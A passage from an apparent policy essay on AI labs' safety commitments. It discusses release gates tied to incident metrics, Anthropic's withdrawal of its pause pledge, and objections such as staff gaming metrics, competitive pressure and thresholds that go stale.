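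The best arrangement available now is probably to have embedded evaluators judge whether OpenAI has met its commitments, and to require the board committee to block the next release after a failure or publish its reasons for allowing it. OpenAI could set this up without a new law, but it could also abolish the arrangement later.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic withdrew a commitment of this kind. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in a version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

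A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and its rivals don't, the companies that take the least care may end up with the most advanced systems. Anthropic also didn't give up slowing down. According to InfoCom, it delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks in 2026 and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

Even so, the episode shows that a company can withdraw a clear commitment. People rely on a promise to pause mainly when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to withdraw the promise.

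The clarity of the pledge still did some good, because it allowed journalists to report that Anthropic had changed its mind. Nobody could tell if OpenAI abandoned its 2023 exit clause, because nobody knows what would have triggered it.

A rule for revising commitments can slow their withdrawal. For example, it might require a company to give six months' notice and keep the old commitments for any model already in training. Customers, lawmakers and employees would have time to respond. The company could still drop the notice requirement along with the commitments, unless a contract or a statute prevented it.

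### Objections

Once releases depend on a number, people at the company will look for ways to improve the number without improving safety. Suppose OpenAI finds only seven of ten incidents before outsiders do, and so fails. Its staff could split each of those seven into four smaller ones, raising the score to 28 out of 31, or just over 90%. An outside judge who groups incidents by cause can prevent this. A second indicator, such as the number of incidents outsiders found first, makes gaming harder, because splitting OpenAI's own incidents would leave that number at three. The company would still be tempted to neglect whatever nobody measures. Ratiu and colleagues' check on the indicators would help, but only after something had gone wrong.

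Disclosure may also bring the most bad publicity and lawsuits to the companies that search hardest for incidents. Measuring the share of incidents a company finds before anyone else does partly corrects for this, because each one it finds improves its score. Thurgood's policy also states that the halt gives a team permission to concentrate on reliability and isn't a punishment. OpenAI could likewise treat reported incidents as a reason to work on reliability and penalize only concealment.

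Common rules would make comparisons between companies fairer. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident reporting protocols. But no protocol can or should stop journalists from writing about a break-in or victims from suing over it, so reporting one honestly will still hurt a company somewhat.

Rivals could also gain from a company's restraint. A halt gives them time to catch up, and they can learn from published measurements how far they have to go. Pachocki acknowledged this when he released the perplexity figures, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. Several companies could adopt the same failure condition, so that all of them give something up. Alternatively, a company could start with a milder consequence, such as restricting access to the new model, and halt releases only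 after a second failure.

OpenAI can't easily use competition to excuse having no commitment. Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal. But shared rules don't bind companies that haven't signed them, and signatories can be slow to act on their own statements. The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models despite public calls to slow down.

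Fixed numbers also become outdated, and sometimes too permissive. Suppose a release gate allows each model's perplexity to be at most 5% lower than the last one's, a fall of about 0.05 in log-perplexity. If the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach is 0.60, the largest permitted step would cover 17% of the remaining distance from 0.90, but 51% from 0.70. If Pachocki is right about larger leaps near that minimum, the limit would loosen just as it became more important.

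A review date fixes part of this, provided the company can't change the number during a test. Rubin (2025) examines preregistration, in which scientists publish their plan before collecting data. He argues that if they may depart from the plan after seeing the data, even to improve the study, the test becomes less severe by an unknown amount. This is a reason for OpenAI to publish the result under the original rule even when an indicator proves faulty. Between reviews, OpenAI can be more careful than a lax number requires, but a number that is too strict would still cause unnecessary delay.
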